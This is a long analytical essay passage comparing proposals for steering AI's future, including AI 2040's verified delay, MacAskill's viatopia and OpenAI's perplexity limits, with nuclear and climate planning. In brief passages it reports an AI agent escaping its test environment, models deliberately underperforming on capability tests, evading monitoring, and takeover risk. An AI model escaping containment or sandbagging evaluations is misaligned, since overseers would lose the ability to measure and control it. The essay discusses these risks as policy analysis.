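Kokotajlo argued that governments and companies could spy on people even more easily in Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. He also said that Plan A would still work with much more private computing. If so, "AI 2040" should probably raise its limit, since that could answer part of the objection without weakening the plan much.

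Since the plan came out, Kokotajlo has concluded that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He thinks this would slow China too, because much Chinese progress builds on American progress. It would also avoid having to settle the whole treaty before anyone acts.

### The case for a complete halt

Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts it would work. He expects researchers who use AI to study AI safety to reach wrong answers and proceed anyway. He thinks the plan's main value is that it might produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S.

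The authors are sympathetic to Plan S but think it would be harder to agree on and would not last. Alexander notes that the nuclear treaties START and New START lasted about three decades between them, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The team's own estimate shows what this means for a long halt. If a deal has an even chance of surviving the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, and the risk of collapse is the same every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is

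0.5^(*t*/11).

That is about 21% for 25 years and 4% for 50 years. If these odds are right, a second race is likely, which is a reason to use the time before it well.

But the odds for Plan A may not apply to a halt. A ban on training more powerful models could be easier to check than a limit that changes every year, and governments would have fewer new capabilities to argue over. Some supporters of a halt would also close the factories that make advanced chips, so that any later race would begin with less computing power instead of more. AI 2040 considers that version plausible but raises the concern that a secret project would matter more if everyone else had stopped, since even slow progress could put it ahead.

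The choice between the two plans thus depends partly on facts nobody knows yet, such as how long a deal would last and whether AI can help make its successors safe. It also depends on values, because a longer delay postpones cures for diseases, and people differ about how many lives they would risk to make catastrophe less likely.

### Readers who doubt that superintelligence is near

Many critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that he found the whole scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start. Krier thinks AI 2040 moves too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that replace nearly all labour, and he would rather let societies adapt by trial and error. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned about making the latest models safe if companies had paused in 2023. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, replied that Plan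 A lets AI improve quickly and pauses only at the level of top human experts, where there is much more to learn.

Recent progress gives AI 2040 some support. By September 2026 Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code and was speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). AI 2027 had described this kind of automation. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. But automating research doesn't guarantee superintelligence, and even a factory with very clever designers still needs permits, suppliers and customers.

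Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably close, but he accepts that if it is not coming before 2050, something like Plan A would be a very large mistake, because governments would have restricted computing and weakened property rights to avoid a danger that was decades away.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, doesn't know which of these worlds he lives in. He suggested that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic, and take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them appear. Both sides could accept this, since sceptics expect the signs never to appear and worried people expect that they will. Mowshowitz replied that nobody has the authority to make such a bargain, and that people have already rushed past many supposed red lines. The signs could also come too late, since AI research could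 be automated before unemployment rises at all. Warning signs inside the laboratories would probably work better, provided outsiders could see them.

### A good ending that some people dislike

Other readers accept that Plan A could happen but don't want it. One called a handover within little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". Kokotajlo himself calls the experience of living through the years before it "bewildering and scary". He expects people to have fine homes and more money than they need, but he also expects old political factions and many ideologies to disappear.

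"AI 2040" usually defends its recommended path by arguing that the alternatives are worse. This works against someone who would otherwise choose Plan D, because extinction and dictatorship are worse than having no job, but not against someone who would choose Plan S.

Much of what people dislike also happens before superintelligence. Employment falls to 8% while AI is still at the level of top human experts, a level the two governments deliberately allow. AI 2040 puts the ceiling there on the grounds that people could still control such systems and learn from them. But the ceiling also determines what kind of society people live in for most of the 2030s, so someone who cares most about work or about keeping society recognisable would put it lower, even if the higher ceiling were perfectly safe.

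### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public over whether people should ever give AI this kind of power. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) first reported the dispute, in Axios. According to Newsweek's summary of that report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), some people at Anthropic believe that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control".

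Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post that Castro quotes, he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

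Amodei opposes letting AI govern but would often let it complete a task alone, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which reproduces Axios's report. Plan A does almost the opposite. Its leaders keep the daily business of government, while AI gets the final say over whether a country can launch its missiles. Plan A gives AI this power for the sake of security, but Amodei says security is one of two things for which society should never give up self-determination.

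A supporter of Plan A could answer that self-determination survives if citizens vote for the handover. Amodei himself wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", which would include a referendum. But a vote in 2040 would bind people in 2060 who might want the missiles back. China's citizens would also need some way to consent, but the plan relies on China's existing government to sign on their behalf.

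The task-by-task approach also has a weakness, which is that it could lead to a handover nobody voted on. A government could let AI draft its laws, then screen its intelligence reports, then advise on each military decision, treating each as a separate task. Mowshowitz expects competition to push people in this direction, because those who refuse would fall behind. Plan A at least gives people a date and a list of powers to debate.

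## Aiming for a good intermediate state instead of a final one

Readers who accept most of Plan A can still strongly object to its last step, the handover of 2040. William MacAskill thinks people could choose a direction now and leave questions like that open. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research non-profit where he works, he proposes aiming for a "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will help.

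A viatopia is an intermediate state, like the minimization point of 2,000 warheads, but it is much harder to measure. MacAskill (2026) formally defines it in a footnote to the forum version of his paper, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A "best feasible outcome" is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and ordinary failures are worth nothing. A society with a 50% chance of the best outcome just qualifies. If it also has a 10% risk of a disaster worth −100, it needs a 60% chance of the best outcome to qualify.

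Anyone making this calculation must first decide what makes an outcome good. A society that will probably fill the galaxy with digital minds could easily qualify as a good intermediate state for someone who thinks such minds would flourish, but not for someone who thinks they would feel nothing. MacAskill wants the idea to be useful to people with many moral views, which depends largely on whether they can agree on what the intermediate state should look like even though they would rate it differently.

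### Against utopias, and against one problem at a time

MacAskill argues against aiming for a perfect society because, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, writers have described ideal societies that now look repellent. Each generation was confident about its own. He often cites Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. Any utopia that people design today probably contains a similarly serious mistake.

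David Mathers, commenting on the forum version, asked why people should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. MacAskill's examples suggest that describing an intermediate state takes less knowledge. You can know that a nuclear war would ruin almost every plan without knowing which plan is best. This is convincing for catastrophes, but much less so for questions such as whether AI systems should have votes, where a confident mistake seems just as likely as it is when describing a utopia.

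The usual alternative to utopias is to fix the most urgent problem and then the next one. The philosopher Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar idea "protopia". MacAskill objects that this approach gives no way to rank problems that arrive together. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring many problems at once, including AI takeover, new weapons, seizures of power, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of space. Solving one can make another worse. For example, faster AI progress might cure diseases sooner but leave less time to prevent a takeover.

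In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the host Rob Wiblin pointed out that if AI could kill everyone soon, that is an urgent problem too. MacAskill replied that such a risk is harder to evaluate than poverty or disease, and that the piecemeal approach still wouldn't tell anyone which matters more. This seems too harsh, because a piecemeal reformer can count likely deaths and deal with irreversible harms first without any picture of the ideal society. The objection is stronger for decisions that hurt nobody at the time. For example, a reformer who waits for problems to become urgent might ignore who owns distant planets until somebody has claimed them.

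### What the waystation would contain

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. Good health is useful to a future priest and to a future pianist. MacAskill proposes equivalents for a whole society:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to coordinate, so that countries avoid wars and other contests that leave everyone worse off
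- the ability to gain from trade
- very low risk of catastrophe

A rich and safe society could still drift into a terrible future, so he adds conditions for steering toward a good one. Many futures should remain possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win out over time. Decisions should help people get what they value, and these arrangements should be hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional.

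### Could people with opposed values accept the list?

A society with abundance could still choose to live simply, but that choice is harder for a group than for one person. If the economy around a farming village grows a hundredfold, land prices will rise and many of the village's children will leave, whatever their parents think of wealth. People who want everyone to consume less, like the egalitarians in the Dutch climate models, would see abundance as a threat to the life they value. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, expects most people to be satisfied once AI has met their main needs. If so, few will object to abundance or want to take large risks for more of it.

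Many people support keeping options open, but they disagree about which ones. Some people regard any world with superintelligence as a failure, so for them the important option is never to build it, and that option is lost once anyone does. Tristan Katz, another commenter, wanted any positive vision of life after superintelligence to carry a disclaimer that people should be trying to avoid that future, at least until they know how to make it safe.

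MacAskill explains that stability can also conflict with keeping options open. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines rulers who secure their power for ten years and use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty. A rule that makes good institutions hard to overturn would protect bad ones too. His answer in the 80,000 Hours interview is the American Constitutional Convention, where a few dozen people argued for nearly four months and agreed mainly on procedures, which later generations could use to change almost anything else. That is a good model, but even procedures can contain their writers' mistakes, and the same constitution barred Congress from ending the slave trade before 1808.

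If better arguments are required to win, someone has to judge which arguments are better. Wei Dai, who also commented on the essay, observed that people disagree strongly about this and that most lack the ability or the philosophical training to reflect well. He thought a solution would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. He added that people often adopt moral views to gain status, and that they would lose status by admitting this.

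MacAskill accepts part of this. He told 80,000 Hours that some religious believers might refuse to consider rival views, and that future technology could let them shield themselves from such views completely. To a believer who thinks doubt is a sin, a society that encourages reflection already favors the opposing view. A more modest condition would be that nobody may stop other people from arguing or leaving. More people could accept this condition, and nobody would have to judge the arguments, but it would not ensure that the better arguments win.

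### Markets instead of arguments

A commenter named Simon suggested that markets might be the best route to a viatopia. Governments would prevent any one company from controlling superintelligence and would tax activities that harm others, such as pollution. The future would then emerge from what people buy and sell, and nobody would have to judge whose idea of a good life is correct. Simon cited two theorems of welfare economics in support.

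Toby Ord, a philosopher who developed the long reflection with MacAskill, replied that the theorems show less than people think. The first is that a market without failures reaches a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. A world where one person has everything and eight billion are miserable can be such a point, because helping them would cost the one person something. The second is that a market can reach the best such point, but only after the right transfer of wealth, which may have to be enormous. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential and suggested that existing tax and competition authorities might be able to handle it.

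Simon's proposal is more concrete than anything in MacAskill's list. But people with opposed values would disagree about the size of the transfer, and people with more money have more influence in markets. The proposal therefore replaces a philosophical dispute with one about tax policy, which parliaments can settle.

MacAskill's own hopes also rest largely on trade. He doubts that everyone would converge on the same values even after long reflection, so he prefers a compromise between groups that want different things. One group might care mainly about the Earth and its surroundings, while another wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere. If the first keeps the solar system and the second gets distant stars, each could have 99.99% of what it wants. Such a deal fails if two groups want the same stars for different purposes. MacAskill says his biggest worry about this approach is extortion.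 If vegetarians paid farmers to close cruel farms, someone could threaten to open the cruellest farm imaginable unless they paid him too.

### How many people should hold power?

Mathers noticed that MacAskill's essay didn't mention concentrated power or wealth. In the interview, MacAskill said he strongly favours spreading power, although some people who worry about extinction would rather have one or a few actors in charge during the dangerous years. *How to make the future better* suggests practical steps, such as buying military AI from several suppliers and giving citizens AI advisers.

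Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to calculate how widely to spread power. In its simplest model, a few powerholders have the correct values and would devote their resources to them. A few rivals want distant resources for something incompatible with those values, and everyone else is content with nearby resources. If *B* powerholders have the correct values and *R* are rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value.

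Suppose that one person in 10,000 has the correct values, one in 10,000 is a rival, and people come to power at random. The average result for *N* powerholders is then

½ × [1 − (1 − 0.0002)^*N*].

The factor of one half reflects that the two kinds are equally common, and the term in brackets is the chance that at least one of either kind has power. The model can also include "destroyers", any one of whom would ruin everything. The last column of the table assumes one destroyer per million people.

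| People with power | Value achieved, no destroyers | Value achieved, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 100 million | 50% | Almost nothing |

Forethought thinks a single person probably couldn't destroy as much as the last column shows, so it doesn't take the column literally, as an argument against democracy. From several such models it gets a range of 10,000 to a million powerholders, but it guesses that the best number is higher because the models leave out fairness and the kind of people who seize power.

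The model is more useful for showing why a coup by a handful of people would be so bad than for finding an ideal number. It also isn't neutral between worldviews, because "correct" values here are the ones the article's author would endorse on reflection, which include filling the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. Someone who wanted to leave space untouched would count people with those values as rivals.

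### The long reflection

Viatopia grew out of an older proposal, the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then work out what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. *Long reflection* collects other suggested lengths, from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one of several possible viatopias. Another is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities each try their own ideal and anyone may leave.

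*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* excerpts the economist's criticism of the idea. Hanson argued that ordinary choices add up within decades to changes that people could undo only at enormous cost, and that preventing such changes for centuries would require something that deserves the name "world government". He added that people would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal, and that the reflection might never end if a small group could veto its end. One participant in the discussion replied that a reflection could forbid only irreversible changes and allow those that are hard to reverse. Another answered that almost nothing except extinction is irreversible if cost doesn't matter.

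Stocker adds, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, that eliminating the risk of nuclear war before the reflection might take a world government, but whether to have one is the sort of question the reflection should decide. Each group would also have a reason to cheat by setting out for the stars first, if the first to reach them gains a great deal and everyone expects somebody to go early. And the reflection might produce no answer. Athens and Sparta each realised some genuine goods that the other had to give up, and more debate would not have combined them.

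*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that people might think less clearly if growth stopped. In business and engineering, wrong beliefs lead to failure. Without growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments to do so. This argument is speculative, and the essay acknowledges that the long reflection may not require an end to growth. Still, the argument is a good reason not to assume that extra time means better thinking.

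Hanson's and Stocker's objections are much weaker if the reflection is short. MacAskill now writes that it might not need to last long, because superintelligence could do so much of the thinking. Torges (2026) doubts this in *How long is the long reflection?*, published by Forethought in November, because AI can speed up learning facts, but people change what they value at a human pace. If that is right, a reflection of a few weeks could produce excellent reports that hardly anyone has taken to heart.

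In MacAskill's most practical proposal, the country that leads in AI would pause development for one month and then decide whether to extend the pause. Once AI reached human level, the leading country could invite all countries to spend a month writing a constitution, which might last only a year before they renegotiated it. One reader warned that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, would see the first month as a slippery slope.

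### Would three opponents accept ten years?

Suppose governments propose to hold AI below superintelligence for ten years, about as long as the delay in Plan A, while people everywhere debate what to do next. Existing AI would stay in use. A religious traditionalist, an egalitarian and an accelerationist each have to decide whether to agree. Real members of these groups would differ among themselves.

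The traditionalist would probably welcome the delay, because it protects family and religious life from sudden change. He would value the reflection less, since he thinks he already knows how people should live. He could agree if the debate's conclusions were not binding on his community.

The egalitarian doesn't object to reflection, but ten years is a long time to leave today's owners in charge of AI. Poor people would also wait longer for cures and cheap goods. She might agree if the companies shared the profits from existing systems and poor countries had a real say in the debate.

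The accelerationist would count the lives lost by waiting. If superintelligence would save five million lives a year, a ten-year delay would lose 50 million, or about 0.6% of the eight billion people alive. Counting only those people, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. An accelerationist who believed it would do so could agree to the delay. Accelerationists would refuse if they think the risk is tiny, expect governments to waste the time, or object on principle to governments having the power to stop research.

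Even if all three agreed to start the delay, they would want different rules for ending it. If the delay lapses unless everyone votes to extend it, the accelerationist can end it after ten years. If it continues until everyone votes to end it, the traditionalist can make it permanent, which is what Hanson fears. Under majority voting, the egalitarian has the deciding vote and can demand concessions in return for it. They would have to choose one of these rules before any reflection began.

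MacAskill's one-month pause would be easier for the accelerationist to accept at first, but reaching ten years would take 119 one-month extensions. If each had an independent 99% chance of passing, the chance of reaching ten years would be 0.99¹¹⁹, or about 30%. At 95% each, it would be about 0.2%. Longer extensions would improve the odds, but the accelerationist would have to agree each time to more of the delay he originally refused.

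## What carries over from arms control and climate to AI

The ten cases answer the four questions about a chosen future very differently.

| Case | Who chose the future? | How could anyone tell it had arrived? | How did they build the route? | What happened when people disagreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear abolition | Statesmen and scholars, later most governments | A count of warheads, which leaves out the ability to rebuild | Backwards from zero, in stages | Nuclear-armed states kept their weapons |
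| Crossroads and Horizon 2045 | Opponents of nuclear weapons | Zero by 2045, in several senses of "zero" | Stories with a fixed ending, then trial and error | Believers in deterrence took no part |
| Climate pathways | Governments chose the limit, modellers the rest | Degrees, converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide | The cheapest way to stay within a budget | Modellers accepted some of the complaints about fairness |
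| The energy agency's net-zero scenario | The agency, at Britain's request | Net-zero energy emissions in 2050 | Backwards, with over 400 milestones | The United States threatened to leave |
| Dutch climate models and Nature Futures | Modellers, then workshop participants | Growth and warming in the models, nothing comparable for nature | Forwards in the models, left open for nature | The results displayed it without resolving it |
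| Mont Fleur | 22 South Africans, many of them opponents | Steady growth, with poor people gaining fastest | Forwards, through three questions | They agreed on ten years but not on what should follow |
| British and Brussels AI scenarios | Nobody, since users pick their own goal | Scores or yes-or-no factors | Forwards | Users have to settle it |
| Visions of AI | Mostly organisers and experts | Phrases such as "shared prosperity" | Often not at all | It surfaced once people proposed actions |
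| AI 2040 | Six authors | A ceiling on capability, then a handover | Year by year, to test a policy | Critics attacked the speed, the treaty and the ending |
| Viatopia | One philosopher | At least half the value of the best feasible outcome | By listing conditions, without dates | He left it for a later debate |

The temperature limit is the only number in the table that almost all governments have adopted, and no AI case has anything like it. Whether AI policy could follow the same course depends on six conditions: a measurable goal, agreement on facts, verification, time to revise the plan, the ability to reverse mistakes, and evaluators whose values the process does not change.

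### Warheads, degrees and perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a number for AI. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. For a text of *N* tokens,

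log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*i*)

where *p*(*i*) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.8 means about 45%.

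Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 and admits that he doesn't know what they will be.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea a week later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should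 be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code and being helpful. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures behind this objection:

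| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. GPT-4o scores 22 points below o3. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the limit would have missed roughly a year and a half of progress. This estimate is rough because Kaplan used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

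The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's other objections. Developers could change their training methods to make the score look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI departing from human intentions.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied models that anyone can download and found that capability at a given perplexity still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

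These objections rule out a limit based on perplexity alone. But Pachocki had already identified the missing second stage as a problem and proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan would add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That is a better set, though a finished model might recognise a capability test and deliberately do badly. This is probably harder to do on a perplexity test, where every token counts towards the score.

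Warhead counts and temperatures are incomplete measures too, but they are much harder to distort. A government can't lower its warhead count without dismantling or hiding warheads. No country can lower the measured global average temperature by changing how it reads its own thermometers, because many others take readings as well. Under a perplexity limit, a company wants a bad score and can make its model score badly on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable even though its perplexity would be infinite.

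Comparing models from different companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their error per token. If two models each make a total error of 90 on the same passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120, they score 0.9 and 0.75 even though neither predicted it better. Measuring error per character on a shared text would fix this.

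The number also serves a different purpose. People who want zero warheads want that for its own sake, but a log-perplexity limit of 0.75 is only a means of slowing development, and it could do so without anyone agreeing where development should lead. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Governments also chose 2°C somewhat arbitrarily, but scientists could at least estimate what 2°C or 3°C would do to harvests and coastlines. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which perplexity (post quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

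### Two beliefs and two strategies

Climate negotiators mostly accept the same physics but argue about who should pay. Both sides in arms control have known since Hiroshima what nuclear weapons do, although they still dispute whether deterrence works. People planning for AI have a more basic disagreement about whether the advanced AI they want to control will exist soon and how quickly it would change society.

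In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but not quickly, because they think people and organisations will change too slowly. Their chart plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. They place many AI chief executives among those who take only the potential seriously, and themselves in the "missing quadrant" of people who take both seriously. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026), they give the example of drug discovery. AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years, so it makes sense to redesign the trials.

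They favour resilience, meaning a society that can absorb shocks and recover from them, and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. AI 2040 recommends a verified delay instead. Arranging these strategies like the Dutch modellers' utopias and dystopias shows what each would do in a world it was not designed for:

| Strategy | Superintelligence comes soon | AI spreads slowly |
|---|---|---|
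| Verified delay | **Match:** researchers gain years to make AI trustworthy | **Mismatch:** governments restrict computing to stop a danger that is decades away |
| Resilience | **Mismatch:** AI outgrows people's control while reforms are half finished | **Match:** institutions adapt as AI spreads, and fix problems along the way |

In the upper mismatch, hospitals are still learning to use the models they already have while inspectors hold back better ones. Patients wait longer for new treatments, and whoever controls the inspectors gains power over everyone's computing. The mistake would also be hard to detect, because if nothing terrible happened, supporters would credit the delay and critics would say it was never needed, much as people argue about nuclear deterrence.

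In the lower mismatch, a government spends ten years strengthening hospitals, banks and courts, but AI companies automate their own research in the second year. Better backups and faster courts would help with fraud, cyberattacks and job losses but would do little against a system that could outwit all the institutions at once.

The second mistake is worse if it ends in extinction, which seems to favour delay. But that argument requires an estimate of how likely each column is, since a government can't halt every technology that might conceivably kill everyone. It also assumes that the harm of the first mistake is temporary, but a state that has learned to monitor all computing may not give up that power.

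Both columns can also be true. A company could build superintelligence in 2028 while most hospitals were still running software from 2020. The dispute depends on whether an AI has to spread through society before it can do catastrophic harm. AI has to spread to cause mass unemployment, so slow adoption would give people time, but it may not have to spread for a takeover that starts inside a company's data centre. Kapoor and colleagues want research on whether AI can automate its own development, which would help to answer the question.

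Some facts could show which column the world is in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how companies divide their computing power. Both camps would learn from those figures and could ask for them without giving up their strategies.

### Verification and the Baruch Plan

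OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and that the company said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company is more likely to hold back if it can check that its rivals are holding back too.

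Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would need skilled outside auditors, who could read a company's training code and data and try to draw out abilities it had deliberately hidden. Reading the code would reveal the company's most valuable secrets, so this is more intrusive than counting warheads, which an inspector can do without learning how to build one. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its internal risk teams, but it has offered this voluntarily.

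The closest historical precedent for handing a whole technology to inspectors is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, starting with uranium mines. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing bombs destroyed before controls began. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

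In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this period for lessons about other technologies. They found that radical plans can win broad support when people face a technology this dangerous, but the support may be shallow or cynical. Secrecy mattered a great deal and may have done harm. Scientists had influence, though they needed political skill to use it, and policymakers mostly muddled through rather than following a grand strategy.

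The most useful part of this history is the dispute over the order of steps. The country in the lead wanted controls first, because it could keep its advantage until they worked, while the country behind wanted that advantage removed first. An American plan that freezes every country's AI capability before sharing the benefits would invite the same objection from China.

The failure of the 1946 negotiations over the atomic bomb doesn't show that international control of AI is impossible. Only one country had the bomb then, while both the United States and China have advanced AI, so a treaty would require less trust from the weaker side. AI is harder to control in one respect, because a thief can copy a trained model but not uranium, and easier in another, because very few factories can make advanced chips. The world's survival since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 is poor evidence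 that it would survive a failure to control AI, because nobody would be left to study the outcome if humanity had gone extinct.

### How much time there is to revise a plan

Governments review the Non-Proliferation Treaty and submit new climate pledges every five years, which may be too infrequent for AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7, where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities, would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate and about eight months at the later one.

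The later rate comes from less than a year of models, so it could easily change. Mowshowitz also mentions Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Still, if a standards body took two years to agree on a limit, every leading company could have passed it by then.

A limit would slow AI progress, but progress could partly catch up once the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods and save them for later. If these discoveries continued at the current rate, lifting a two-year limit could quickly lower log-perplexity by 0.31, more than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the newest models. Researchers who can't train large models would probably discover less, so the actual drop should be smaller. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on training methods, but they support the limit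 even without this, because slower progress now is still useful and governments could lift the limit gradually.

All these calculations assume that society goes on as before while the numbers change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises AI scenarios for making the same assumption. Jedlička focuses on two accounts of gradual disaster, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI erodes human influence over the economy, culture and politics. In both accounts, according to Jedlička, the feedback only makes matters worse, and people lose their jobs and their say in government without organising serious opposition.

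Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology, even when the belief is false. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. In the same way, the expectation of superintelligence could cause strikes, bans, panic buying of chips or a political realignment before anyone builds it. Jedlička calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity".

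This seems right, and it applies to more scenarios than the two in the critique. The Centre for Future Generations left public backlash out of the factors it used to build its futures, and America makes only good decisions in Plan A. But adding social reactions would not necessarily make the scenarios more hopeful. Jedlička's list includes attachment as well as resistance, and people who love their AI companions could vote against limits that others want. Scenario writers could at least test both by asking who would lose from each step and what those people could do to stop it.

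### Mistakes that people can undo

A government that regretted nuclear abolition could rebuild its warheads within months or years. Climate damage is only partly reversible, because temperatures can fall again but extinct species can't return. Planners in both fields have been able to correct some of their large mistakes.

Many steps in AI are just as reversible. A ministry that lets AI draft its budget can go back to human officials as long as it still employs people who can write one. Others are permanent from the start. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies, and the handover in Plan A could be just as permanent.

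A delay can cause permanent losses, since some people may die waiting for a cure. People who want to wait often say that a delay keeps options open, which is true in the sense that a government can always end it. Reversibility alone therefore isn't enough to choose between the strategies, but it is a good reason to demand far more evidence for a permanent step than for one that parliament could repeal next year.

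### When the future changes its judges

If countries abolished nuclear weapons by 2045, the people judging the result would want much the same security as people want today. AI could change what people want, and therefore how they judge the outcome. If voters approved a handover to AI in 2040, after ten years of taking its advice on their health, marriages and politics, a large majority might show that the handover was wise, or only that voters had got used to relying on AI.

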